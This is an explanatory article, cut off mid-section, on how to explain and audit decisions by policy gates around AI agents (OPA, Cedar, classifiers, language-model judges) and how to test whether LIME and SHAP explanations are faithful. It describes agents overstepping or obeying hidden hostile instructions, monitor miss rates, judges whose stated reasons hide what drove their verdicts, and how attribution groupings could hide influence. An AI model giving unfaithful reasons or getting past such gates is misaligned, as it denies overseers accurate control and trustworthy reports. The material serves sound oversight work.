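# Explaining policy-gate decisions with LIME and SHAP, and testing whether the explanations are faithful

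## What a policy gate does and what counts as a faithful explanation

A policy gate checks a proposed action before it is carried out and either allows it, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. Developers put such gates around AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks the next step and carries it out with tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A language model can misread an instruction or follow a hostile one hidden in a web page, and the gate is meant to stop the resulting action whatever the cause.

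An agent drafts an e-mail for an employee, attaches a file and tries to send it. A policy gate blocks the message, and the employee asks why. If the gate uses written rules, someone can look up the answer. Some gates produce a written reason with the verdict. If neither is available, an analyst can probe the gate from outside by changing the request a little at a time and recording what happens to the output. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods of this kind. Each gives every input a number for its influence on the output, but the analyst needs to do further work to find out whether those numbers describe how the gate reached its decision.

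### Rule engines, scored gates and language-model judges

A rule engine evaluates written rules and gives the same answer for the same input. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells for agents. The gate sits between the agent and its tools, blocks every call by default, and allows only calls that a written policy permits. One sample policy permits a bulk discount if the customer has the Platinum tier and orders at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A rule engine can therefore apply its rules correctly to a wrong fact, and an explanation of the decision doesn't show whether the facts are correct.

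A scored gate computes a number from the input and compares it with a threshold. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an interface that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each safety check, such as a check for text meant to hijack the model. The customer sets the threshold and decides what happens above it. For example, one customer might block at 0.8 and send anything between 0.5 and 0.8 to a person. Such scores often come from a classifier trained on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that traditional safety classifiers are not trained on the policy itself. People label thousands of examples under the policy, and training finds a boundary that separates the labels, so an explanation of the e-mail's 0.83 score cannot cite a clause that the classifier applied.

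A language-model judge is given an action, often with a written policy, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and outputs a conclusion and its reasoning, so a developer can change the policy by editing text instead of retraining a classifier. It makes many mistakes. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test that supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them.

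These kinds of gate overlap. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guardrail for agents' actions that is a scored gate but uses a language model to extract its rules from policy documents. The guardrail attaches learned weights to the rules and returns a safety label, a list of violated rules and a textual explanation. The label depends on whether the difference between two probabilities clears a tolerance that the user sets.

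Developers also chain gates. Claude Code, a coding agent, has an "auto mode" that Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Allow rules permit actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder are also permitted. Rules that deny an action take effect before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's configuration reference. Everything else goes to a language model, which first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err toward blocking, and then reasons at length about only the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls, the quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the full pipeline let 17% through. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to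 a person. Subscribers on several plans now get auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Anyone explaining a block in a chain first has to find out which stage produced it. If a deny rule fired, the classifier never ran, so even a flawless analysis of the classifier would not explain the block.

### The example rule

A small rule makes the problem concrete. It uses four yes/no facts about the e-mail:

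| Fact | True when | The blocked e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| M | the company manages the sending device | true |
| E | the recipient is external | true |
| C | the attachment is confidential | true |
| N | no approval is on file | true |

The gate blocks if M is false, or if E, C and N are all true:

block = (not M) or (E and C and N)

N is true when the approval is missing. A gate can get this fact from the record of earlier events. For example, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that require an approval earlier in the same session before a transfer can go ahead, and that can be combined in one policy with facts about the request and a guardrail score.

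Here 1 means block and 0 means allow. Four yes/no facts make sixteen possible requests, and the gate blocks nine of them: the eight with an unmanaged device, and the one with a managed device where E, C and N are all true. The employee's e-mail is that last request, so the true reason for the block is E, C and N together, and the managed device plays no part. Anyone can confirm this by working through the sixteen cases by hand, so we can use the rule to test an explanation method against a known answer before anyone trusts that method on a gate whose reasons nobody knows.

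### What goes into LIME and SHAP, and what comes out

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. Both methods start from one request, described in features that a person can understand, and from the ability to run the gate again on altered copies of that request. LIME fits a simple model to the gate's outputs on the altered copies, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP averages the change that each feature makes to the output over all the orders in which one could add the features. Neither method needs to see inside the gate. An output for every altered copy is enough, so the same procedure applies to a rule engine, to a classifier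 behind an interface and to a language-model judge. (SHAP also has faster versions for particular types of model, and those do use the internals.)

What comes out is an attribution: a list of numbers, one for each feature, stating how much that feature moved the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) treats LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values alike as vectors of this form. For the example rule both methods produce an explanation of the shape

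g(z) = φ₀ + φ_M·z_M + φ_E·z_E + φ_C·z_C + φ_N·z_N

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a starting value, and the other four φ's are the attribution. SHAP requires the sum to equal the gate's output exactly, so for the blocked e-mail φ₀ and the four numbers must add up to 1. LIME only approximates the output.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers of this form satisfies three properties they considered desirable, one of which is the exact sum. This does not prove that SHAP's numbers are the true reasons for a decision, and *A Unified Approach* does not claim that it does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that someone must still decide what the gate's output is when a feature is "absent", and that this choice affects the numbers.

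An attribution from LIME or SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a procedure separate from the gate produces it after the decision. The example rule does not need one because, as Lundberg and Lee observe, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Post-hoc methods are useful when the gate is too complicated to read, but then nobody has a correct explanation to check them against.

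### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Researchers often confuse these qualities, but an explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose the agent sends the same e-mail from an unmanaged laptop, this time with an approval on file. M is now false and N is false. The gate blocks the message because of the device, but the employee is given the explanation "This message would send a confidential attachment to an outside recipient." Both facts are true, and a security team would find the reason plausible, yet it is not why the gate blocked the message. If the employee removes the attachment and sends the message again from the same laptop, the gate still blocks it.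 She could not have told from the wording that the explanation was wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model works. A company that asks its employees whether the gate's explanations "made sense" is measuring plausibility, however carefully it words the survey.

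A language-model judge can give a fluent reason that leaves out a factor that changed its verdict, as Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason, then swapped invented labels between the texts. On creative writing, swapping the dates 2025 and 1950 changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points, and none of its reasons mentioned the dates. On factual answers, GPT-4o's rate shifted by 30 points, and its reasons didn't mention the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual answers, but its verdicts still shifted by 32 points. These figures do not carry over to a current gate, because the models are older, the samples were 100 pairs per condition, and the task was to rate prose rather than to apply a policy.

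Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call the systematic production of such reasons rationalization bias. They test for it by changing an irrelevant label but not the texts, and they count a changed explanation as a failure even if the verdict stays the same. Passing this test shows only that the labels used in it did not influence the judge.

A judge's reasons can also be hallucinated. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy. In the e-mail example, the judge might confidently cite a clause that is not in the policy.

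Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates a process and so loses information, which means it will misrepresent the process for some inputs. Under a strict standard, one such input is enough to reject a method, so every method could be rejected. A graded standard suits gates well because an operator may find that a method is reliable for requests from managed devices and poor for the rest, and can use it accordingly.

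A grade also has to take account of what the reader will do with the explanation. Under the example rule, an explanation of the original block that lists E and C but omits N could score fairly well for getting two of the three facts right, even though it leaves out the one the employee could most easily have corrected.

Probing a gate from outside also cannot reveal the process it uses to decide. A table listing all sixteen requests with their answers would make the same decisions as the example rule by a completely different process. Given the same altered copies, LIME and SHAP return the same numbers for both. Many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption but do not defend it, and the lookup table is a counterexample. When somebody can only query a gate, a "faithful" explanation has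 to mean one that accurately describes how the output depends on the input.

### What the user, the operator and the auditor need to know

Ribeiro and colleagues note that whether an explanation is interpretable depends on its audience. A specialist may be able to read a small probabilistic network, while a layperson may prefer a short list of weighted features. The audiences for a gate's decisions also have different questions.

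The blocked user wants to know what to change. She could get the e-mail through by obtaining an approval, removing the confidential attachment, or writing to a colleague instead. A ranking of four features by influence does not directly give her these options. Sometimes the agent is the first to read the explanation. In Claude Code's auto mode, the denial goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, so an unfaithful reason would lead the agent to fix the wrong thing.

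The operator, who runs the gate, wants to know whether it responds to the right facts across many requests. Accuracy tests may not reveal this. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to one class. A scored gate for e-mail could likewise pass its accuracy tests by relying on a signature line that happened to be common among the blocked messages in its training data. The operator of a chained gate must also know which stage fired, its score, and the threshold applied.

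To check whether a decision followed the written policy, an auditor needs a record of the facts the gate received, the policy version in force and the verdict. If the gate is a rule engine, the auditor can then compare the decision with the policy text, and AWS argues that auditors without a technical background can read its policies. A scored gate has no such text linking the facts to the verdict, and a judge's written reasons may not match what determined its verdict. The auditor then has to rely on an explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies most strongly here. They suggest that when a court receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the court will believe it and act on it. The auditor therefore also needs the results of a faithfulness test.

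## Reading the reasons directly from a rule engine

A rule engine decides whether to block an e-mail by checking written conditions, each of which comes out true or false. Software can record these results as they happen, so an analyst doesn't need to estimate why an e-mail was blocked. Because the record describes how the engine reached its decision, it would distinguish the example rule from a lookup table that gives the same sixteen answers.

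### What Open Policy Agent records

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source rule engine that uses policies written in a language called Rego. According to OPA's *Decision Logs*, an operator can have the engine report each decision as an event. The event contains a unique identifier, the time, the input, the result, the name of the policy the caller asked about, and the revision of the policy files in force. The caller gets the same identifier with the verdict, so a support team can match an employee's complaint to one event. If the policy's author has given the rules identifiers, the event also lists the rules that succeeded, but not those that failed.

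For those, an analyst needs a trace, a step-by-step record of one evaluation. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* gives several settings, including a full trace and one that keeps only the failures. Each event in a trace marks one step: the engine enters a rule, evaluates a condition, finds it false, leaves a rule that succeeded, or goes back to look for another answer. Suppose a company writes the example rule as two OPA rules, one that blocks unmanaged devices and one that blocks unapproved confidential attachments to outsiders. With OPA's speed optimisations off, the trace of the blocked e-mail would run roughly like this:

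```
Enter  block (rule 1)
  Eval   managed == false
  Fail   managed == false
Enter  block (rule 2)
  Eval   external == true
  Eval   confidential == true
  Eval   approval_missing == true
Exit   block (rule 2)
```

Rule 2 succeeded on E, C and N, and rule 1 failed on M. Finding this out did not require fitting a model or choosing a background.

Operators don't have to store a trace for every decision, because they can rerun the evaluation with tracing on, using the input and policy revision from the log. A replay can still give a different result if the policy reads something that changes, such as a reply from another server. OPA can log those values, but it leaves them out when the event would be too large. Operators can also erase or overwrite sensitive fields before the log leaves the engine. The event lists the fields they changed, but an auditor cannot rerun a decision about a recipient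 without the erased address. A missing event doesn't prove that the gate made no decision, because operators can filter events out and OPA drops them above a set rate.

The speed optimisations can also hide some of the reasons for a block. Suppose the agent tries to send the same unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop, so that both rules apply. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* explains that when a group of rules can only produce one value, OPA may stop at the first match, because checking more rules cannot change the result. The trace would then contain only one of the two reasons. If it contains only the laptop rule and the employee moves to a managed laptop, the gate blocks her again because the e-mail is still unapproved. Open Policy Agent's *CLI Reference* lists a switch that turns this early exit off. Early exit also does not apply to sets, so the policy's author can get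 both reasons by having each rule add a message to a set.

### What Cedar returns with a denial

Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's gate for agents, returns its verdict along with a list of "determining policies", which is shorter than a trace. Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids. Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy applies, allows it if only permit policies apply, and denies it if no policy applies. For a denial, the determining policies are the forbid policies that applied. In the documentation's example, Jane asks to view Kevin's photo. One policy permits Jane any action on that photo, while another forbids anyone except the owner from viewing photos tagged Private. Cedar denies the request and names only the forbid policy.

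A policy name is less precise than a trace. If the company wrote the whole example rule as one forbid policy, Cedar would return the same name for all nine blocked requests, and the employee could not tell whether to change laptops or get an approval. She could tell if the company wrote a separate policy for each reason. Cedar lists every forbid policy that applied, so it would return both names for an unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop.

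Cedar skips any policy that causes an error and reports its identifier separately. Its designers wanted to prevent one faulty policy from making an application deny everything, but skipping a forbid policy can allow a request that should be denied. For example, if the policy on confidential attachments fails because the approval record lacks a field, a permit policy can let the e-mail through. OPA has a similar default. According to Open Policy Agent's *Debugging Rego Policies*, a built-in function that fails leaves its condition undefined instead of raising an error. The rule then doesn't fire, and an explanation that leaves out errors will miss the cause.

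### When no rule fired

Denial by default is harder to explain, because no rule produced it. AWS's general permission system, Identity and Access Management, has the same problem. AWS calls a denial explicit if a policy contains a deny statement for the action, and implicit if no deny or allow statement applies. For explicit denials, its error messages used to give only the type of policy. In January 2026, AWS began to identify the exact policy for requests within one account or organisation (AWS, 2026), but an implicit denial has no responsible policy to identify.

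The example rule can produce either kind of denial, depending on how the company writes it. The two block rules give a denial with a named cause. The company could instead write three rules that allow, and deny everything else:

allow if M and not E  
allow if M and not C  
allow if M and not N

All sixteen decisions stay the same. But none of the three rules applies to the blocked e-mail, so Cedar would return a denial with an empty list of determining policies. OPA's trace could contain almost as little information. Open Policy Agent's *Optimizing OPA* describes an index that, before evaluation starts, selects the rules that could match an input and ignores the rest. If the three rules test their facts with simple equalities, the index can discard them all, because each needs a value the e-mail doesn't have. The verdict then comes from a default line in the policy, which gives no reason.

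Explaining such a denial requires evaluating the rules that did not fire. With OPA's index off, the trace shows each of the three allow rules failing on one fact. Glama's *Explain why a Rego query is undefined* lists a tool that finds the condition blocking each rule, including rules that the index removed. Oso, an authorisation service, has an "Explain" page that lists every path by which the policy could have allowed the request and the facts each path needs.

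Ordinary evaluation can still stop before checking every condition. If each allow rule tests the device first, each rule fails on M for the unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop, and the trace leaves out E, C and N. *Explain mode*, the manual page of a small rule engine, describes a setting that evaluates the remaining conditions after a mismatch. This takes longer but gives a complete trace.

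Open Policy Agent (OPA) can also return the conditions a request must still meet to be allowed. The caller marks some facts as unknown, and OPA applies the policy to the rest. For the blocked e-mail, with the device known and the other three facts unknown, the conditions amount to three alternatives: an internal recipient, an attachment that isn't confidential, or an approval on file. If the device is unmanaged and the caller treats that fact as known, OPA returns no conditions, meaning that no values of the unknown facts would get the e-mail allowed.

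### Minimal sufficient reasons and counterfactuals

Traces depend on how someone wrote the policy and on the order in which the engine evaluated it. A minimal sufficient reason depends only on the decisions themselves, so it comes out the same for the two block rules and the three allow rules. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give the formal definition, under the name "abductive explanation". Let v be the request and κ(v) the gate's decision on it. A set S of facts is sufficient if

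for every request x: if x agrees with v on every fact in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A sufficient set of facts is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one of them makes it insufficient. One request can have several minimal sufficient reasons of different sizes.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the request that the gate decides differently. Most counterfactuals change more facts than necessary. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore define a "contrastive explanation" as a set of facts that can change the decision if they vary while the others stay fixed, and that contains no smaller set that can do the same.

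All four facts are true of the blocked e-mail. The set {E, C, N} is sufficient because the rule blocks both requests that agree with the e-mail on these facts, namely the e-mail itself and the same e-mail from an unmanaged device. No set without E is sufficient, because the gate allows a request with M, C and N true and E false. The same argument holds for C and for N, so every sufficient set must contain all three. The only other set that does is the full set of four facts, which isn't minimal because it remains sufficient without M. So {E, C, N} is the only minimal sufficient reason.

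The counterfactuals come from the same sixteen cases. Making any one of E, C or N false lifts the block, but making M false does not. All seven requests that the gate allows are counterfactuals for this e-mail, but only three differ from it by a single fact.

M belongs to no minimal sufficient reason, and Huang and Marques-Silva call such a feature irrelevant to the decision, though an attribution may still give it a large number. Its irrelevance holds only for this request, as the other two e-mails show:

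| Blocked request | Minimal sufficient reasons | Smallest changes that lift the block |
|---|---|---|
| Managed device, no approval | {E, C, N} | E; C; N |
| Unmanaged device, approval on file | {M} | M |
| Unmanaged device, no approval | {M} and {E, C, N} | M with E; M with C; M with N |

All three e-mails go to an outside recipient with a confidential attachment. An analyst who has a complete list of the reasons for a block can work out the smallest changes that would lift it without querying the gate again, and can also work out the reasons from a complete list of those changes. To lift a block, a change has to break every reason for it. The last e-mail has two reasons, so the employee must switch to a managed device and also change one of E, C or N. Huang and Marques-Silva state this as a duality, in which each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares a fact with every contrastive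 explanation, and vice versa.

### EXTree and the cheapest change

Any of three changes would get the original e-mail through, but they don't take equal effort. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) describes a system that searches for the change that takes the least effort. It works on attribute-based access control, in which rules grant access according to facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances. Every rule in the system grants access, so a request is denied only by default, when no rule allows it.

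Their example policy has three rules, which grant access to administrators, interns with medium clearance, and HR managers with low clearance. The policy denies a request from an HR manager with medium clearance.

EXTree stores a policy as a tree. Each inner node tests one attribute, each branch stands for one of its values, and each leaf holds rules that allow requests. The system follows the branches that match the request and allows the request if it reaches a leaf. If it finds no matching branch, it denies the request and searches for an explanation, starting at the node where it stopped. The search can move up the tree without penalty, but each step down a branch that doesn't match the request adds the penalty for changing that attribute.

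In the example, changing training carries a penalty of 20, department 50, clearance 70 and role 80. The search may change at most two attributes and move at most three steps from the starting node. Chowdary and Sural compare four versions of the search. The two that explore by depth propose lowering the manager's clearance from medium to low. The two that start with low-penalty changes propose moving the manager from HR to Finance. None of the three printed rules includes Finance, so that proposal depends on a branch that appears only in the drawing of the tree. Under the printed rules, lowering the clearance is the lowest-penalty change that would alter the decision.

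The quality of the answer depends on the costs, which someone has to assign. The paper suggests default ranges of 0–40 for circumstances, 50–90 for attributes of the user and 80–100 for attributes of the resource. An operator of the e-mail gate would need to choose carefully, because C becomes false both when an employee removes the confidential file and when an agent relabels the file as public. If changing the label has a low cost, the explanation may recommend what the policy is meant to prevent.

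An explanation can also reveal too much about the policy. EXTree's definition lets an operator set how visible each attribute is to each reader, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the current implementation offers only visible or hidden. Any path through a hidden value gets an infinite cost. With Finance and two of the clearance levels hidden, the search again proposes lowering the manager's clearance. Hiding too many values leaves users without an answer. In a test on a synthetic policy of 1,000 rules, the search found a change for every denied request when 80% of the values were visible, for 53% when half were visible, and for none when 30% or fewer were visible. The average cost of the changes it found rose from 187 with everything visible to 301 with half visible.

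The shape of the tree made a large difference in the other experiments. On a synthetic policy of 2,000 rules, Chowdary and Sural first built the tree in a standard way, choosing the attributes that best separate the rules. The search that tries low-cost changes first then found an answer for 82% of denied requests, at an average cost of 463. When they put the attributes that are hardest to change at the top, the search found an answer for every request, at an average cost of 214 and in 2.4 milliseconds. Checking every candidate took 29.6 milliseconds and found no answer with a lower cost. But the answers required four changes on average, and a user who has to change four attributes is hardly close to getting access. Answers for a healthcare policy with six rules were more usable, requiring 1.4 changes on average.

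Chowdary and Sural's own results show that the exhaustive version is not globally optimal, although they describe it that way. On the healthcare policy, it returned an average cost of 88.64 with the hard-to-change attributes at the top of the tree. For the same requests, a search that stopped at its first answer averaged 75.45 on a tree with the easy-to-change attributes at the top. The depth limit is a likely cause, since a change that is close to the starting node in one tree may be far away in another. The experiments measured only cost, speed, coverage and search size, not whether people could understand the suggestions or act on them.

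### The cost of exact reasons

Evaluating one request takes little computation. In the part of Rego designed for speed, evaluation time grows no faster than the size of the policy, and according to Open Policy Agent, the index sometimes keeps it constant as the policy grows. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is harder because a reason is sufficient only if every request that shares the chosen facts gets the same decision. With thirty yes/no facts, there are more than a billion possible requests.

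An analyst who wants only one reason can start with all the facts and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the rest are still sufficient. For the blocked e-mail, this takes four checks and removes only M, leaving E, C and N. Each check is a search for a request that shares the remaining facts but gets a different decision. Logic solvers can often do this search quickly for written rules, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of facts left free.

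There may be too many reasons to list. Suppose a gate blocks any request with at least 10 of 20 warning flags, and one request has all 20. Any ten flags are a minimal sufficient reason for the block, so there are 184,756 such reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure of importance based on the full list of reasons, and they acknowledge that it will be difficult to compute for complex models.

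Chowdary and Sural give a worst-case bound for their search that grows exponentially with the number of changes it may make. If the policy has only allow rules and changing each attribute has a fixed weight, a much simpler exact method can find the change with the lowest total weight by adding up the weights of each rule's unmet conditions and taking the smallest total. For 2,000 rules and 22 attributes, as in their larger synthetic policy, this takes at most 44,000 comparisons. Chowdary and Sural argue that scanning the whole policy after each denial scales poorly, and they may be right for a much larger policy. The simple method also fails once rules can forbid, because a change that satisfies an allow rule may trigger a forbid rule.

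### When an estimate is still worth having

Some engines belong to another company and return a verdict but no trace. An analyst can learn about such a gate only by sending it requests, but she still does not need LIME or SHAP if there are only a few facts. She could get every decision from a closed version of the example gate with sixteen queries, then derive the exact reasons from them. With twenty yes/no facts, the full table takes 1,048,576 queries, and a method that works from a sample starts to make sense.

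A rule engine can produce an exact trace for a policy with thousands of interacting rules, but the trace may be too long for anyone to read. AWS tells customers to review all the policies that apply to a denied request as well as the one in the error message, which is a lot of work in a large organisation. In the example with twenty flags, an attribution that gave every flag the same weight would be far more useful than a list of 184,756 reasons. The operator can also check such a summary by changing the request and running it through the engine again.

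Estimation is hardest to avoid when a rule uses a learned score. If a rule blocks every e-mail that scores above 0.8, the trace will correctly show that an employee's e-mail scored 0.83 and exceeded the threshold, but not what in the e-mail produced that score. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems in which a trained model makes the whole access decision. Some of these models, such as decision trees, consist of rules that a person can read, but the survey lists understanding the decisions of the others as an open challenge. When a model supplies only the score, the trace shows how the rule used it, so an analyst needs LIME or SHAP only to explain how the model computed it.

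## Choosing which function, inputs and comparison to explain

Before running LIME or SHAP on the learned part of a gate, an analyst has to choose which output to explain, which inputs to explain it by, and which other request to compare it with. Each choice changes the numbers, but advice to practitioners often skips them. In *From Policy to Prediction*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, Patel (2025) imagines a gate that blocks a 3 a.m. login from a new IP address, and SHAP identifies the time and the address as the reasons. That could mean that they raised a risk score or that they pushed it over the limit. If the score was already over the limit without them, only the first is true. Patel also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average login or with this user's usual ones.

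### The verdict, the score or the distance from the threshold

LIME and SHAP both use changes in the output to weight the inputs, but a yes/no verdict often stays the same when the input changes. For example, the gate that blocks any request with at least 10 of 20 warning flags will still block a request that had all 20 after an analyst removes any ten. If she removes at most ten flags from each altered copy, the gate returns 1 for every copy, and LIME's surrogate, the simple model it fits to the copies, gives each flag a weight of 0. The count of flags, which the gate computes before applying its limit, falls by one with every removal, so explaining the count instead would give all 20 flags the same positive weight.

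The example rule has the same problem with the unapproved e-mail from an unmanaged laptop, because no single change would make the gate allow it. Copies with two or more changes can be allowed, but a gate with many features may require a very large number of copies before enough of them are. According to its documentation, LIME's software takes a function that returns a classifier's probabilities, which a gate that returns only "block" or "allow" doesn't provide.

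A score gives the methods more to work with, but an explanation of it leaves out the threshold. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, demonstrate this with three yes/no features and a system that acts if the score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

With all three features present, the score is 22. A₃ raises it by 20 if added last, 10 if added second, and nothing if added first. Its average contribution over the six possible orders is 10, while A₁ and A₂ contribute 6 each. But A₃ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those reaches the threshold alone. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues explained the decision instead of the score, A₁ and A₂ got 0.5 each and A₃ got 0.

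The operator of a scored gate may still prefer an explanation of the score, because she wants to know what the classifier responds to, including in requests far from the threshold. That explanation can mislead a blocked user, who asked about the verdict.

The analyst can also explain the distance from the threshold, meaning the score minus the threshold. Suppose a gate blocks e-mails at 0.8, the average e-mail scores 0.30, and the employee's e-mail scores 0.83. SHAP's attributions add up to 0.53 whether the analyst explains the score or the distance, because subtracting a constant shifts the starting and final values equally. An explanation of the distance starts at −0.50 and ends at 0.03, so the employee can see that her e-mail only just crossed the threshold. Explaining the distance doesn't fix the problem with A₃, which would still have the largest value. It would show only that the score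 was 21 above the threshold.

A gate that also escalates has two thresholds, so the analyst must say which one she is measuring from. If this gate escalates anything above 0.5 to a person, the e-mail is 0.33 over that threshold. A rule engine has no score, but the analyst can measure distance as the smallest number of facts that must change to lift the block.

The score's units also matter. XGBoost is a common type of classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. For a yes/no XGBoost classifier, SHAP's software by default explains the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A score of 0.83 is 1.59 in log-odds, and a threshold of 0.8 is 1.39. An attribution of 0.20 in log-odds would therefore equal the whole gap between the score and the threshold, which is three percentage points of probability. A reader who mistook the 0.20 for a probability would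 think the feature had moved the score by twenty percentage points. The analyst can ask for probabilities instead, but she must then supply a background dataset. She must also check for herself that the values add up, because according to the documentation the software's own check covers only the untransformed output.

### Raw fields, derived features or the whole run

A program derives the facts in the example rule. It compares the recipient's address with a list of company domains to get E, reads the attachment's label to get C, and searches the approval records to get N. An explanation that uses these derived facts matches the wording of the policy, which helps an auditor, while one that uses the raw fields can expose a mistake in the derivation. For example, if the company forgot to list a subsidiary's domain, E is true for a colleague's address there, and an analyst who looks only at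 E won't see why.

To explain raw fields, an analyst wraps data preparation and the model in one function, so that every altered copy goes through both. Salesforce's *LIME for income prediction* does this for an XGBoost classifier. Its prediction function converts a person's record into the columns the model needs, then runs the model. Some models need a separate column for each value of a field, such as one for each department. Seldon, which makes software for deploying models, documents an option that adds up the SHAP values of those columns into one value for the field. This total can differ from the value the field would get if the analyst changed it as a unit.

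Grouping a field's values can make the field look less important than it is. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, explained one person's result from an income classifier twice, without changing the classifier. When age was given in years, it ranked first, with a SHAP weight of 0.99. When they divided ages into 12 equal intervals and replaced each age with the median for its interval, age dropped to fifth, with a weight of 0.37. In other experiments, they retrained the classifier on grouped ages, and age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking, though some of that movement may reflect the new model rather than the explanation. The operator of an e-mail gate makes a similar choice when she enters the sending time as an hour or as a yes/no fact such as "outside office hours". Someone who wanted to hide a field's influence could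 try different groupings until its SHAP weight fell.

An agent's e-mail is the last step of a longer run, and some gates also read earlier steps, for example to check for an approval in the same session. An explanation of such a gate should include those steps among its inputs. If the gate reads only the e-mail, earlier steps can affect the verdict only by changing the e-mail. Those steps may explain why the agent attached a confidential file, but explaining the agent's behavior is a separate task from explaining the gate's verdict.

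### An average request, a harmless one or the nearest allowed one

When a method treats a feature as absent, it takes the replacement value from the background, which consists of one or more other requests that the method compares with the blocked one.

The original blocked e-mail was sent from a managed laptop. If we compare it with a harmless request, such as an internal e-mail from the same laptop with a public attachment and an approval on file, only E, C and N differ, so only those three can get any credit. If we compare it with the nearest allowed request, which might be the same e-mail with an approval, only N differs, so N gets all the credit. If we compare it with a sample of past e-mails, some of which came from unmanaged devices, M gets a number too, although the managed device played no part in the block. None of these results is a mistake, because each compares the blocked e-mail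 with something different.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that developers and domain experts should choose the comparison to fit the use. A bank manager who asks why the system rejected a loan application may be satisfied to learn that the applicant's income was below average. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan needs a comparison with similar people whose applications succeeded. For a suspicious card payment, the analyst might replace the country of purchase with the cardholder's country of residence, a harmless value specific to that person.

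An average of yes/no facts may describe a request that cannot exist, such as one whose recipient is 60% external, and a rule engine cannot evaluate it. Comparing against a sample of real requests avoids this problem, and SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random ones for tree models. If the analyst supplies no sample, the software can use counts of the training examples that went down each branch of the trees. The comparison is then with the training data, which for a security classifier may contain a much higher share of attacks than normal traffic does.

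If the comparison is a harmless request, someone has to decide what counts as harmless. Comparing with the nearest allowed request comes closest to answering the blocked user's question, but the original e-mail has three nearest allowed requests. If the analyst picks the one with an approval, the employee won't learn from the explanation that she could also have removed the attachment.

### A zero-trust gate for AWS

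Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, propose a gate that attaches an explanation to every decision. "Zero trust" means that the gate keeps checking a user's actions after login instead of trusting the whole session. Each action gets a score from eight features, such as the reputation of the IP address and the number of calls to AWS services per hour:

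score = w₁·f₁ + … + w₈·f₈ + 0.08·s

Every feature f lies between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The last term, s, also lies between 0 and 1 and comes from an Isolation Forest, a model that learns what normal records look like and flags those that deviate. The preprint reports scores out of 100. The session continues if the score is below 50. At 50 or above, the user must pass an extra authentication step, and at 80 or above, the gate restricts the session.

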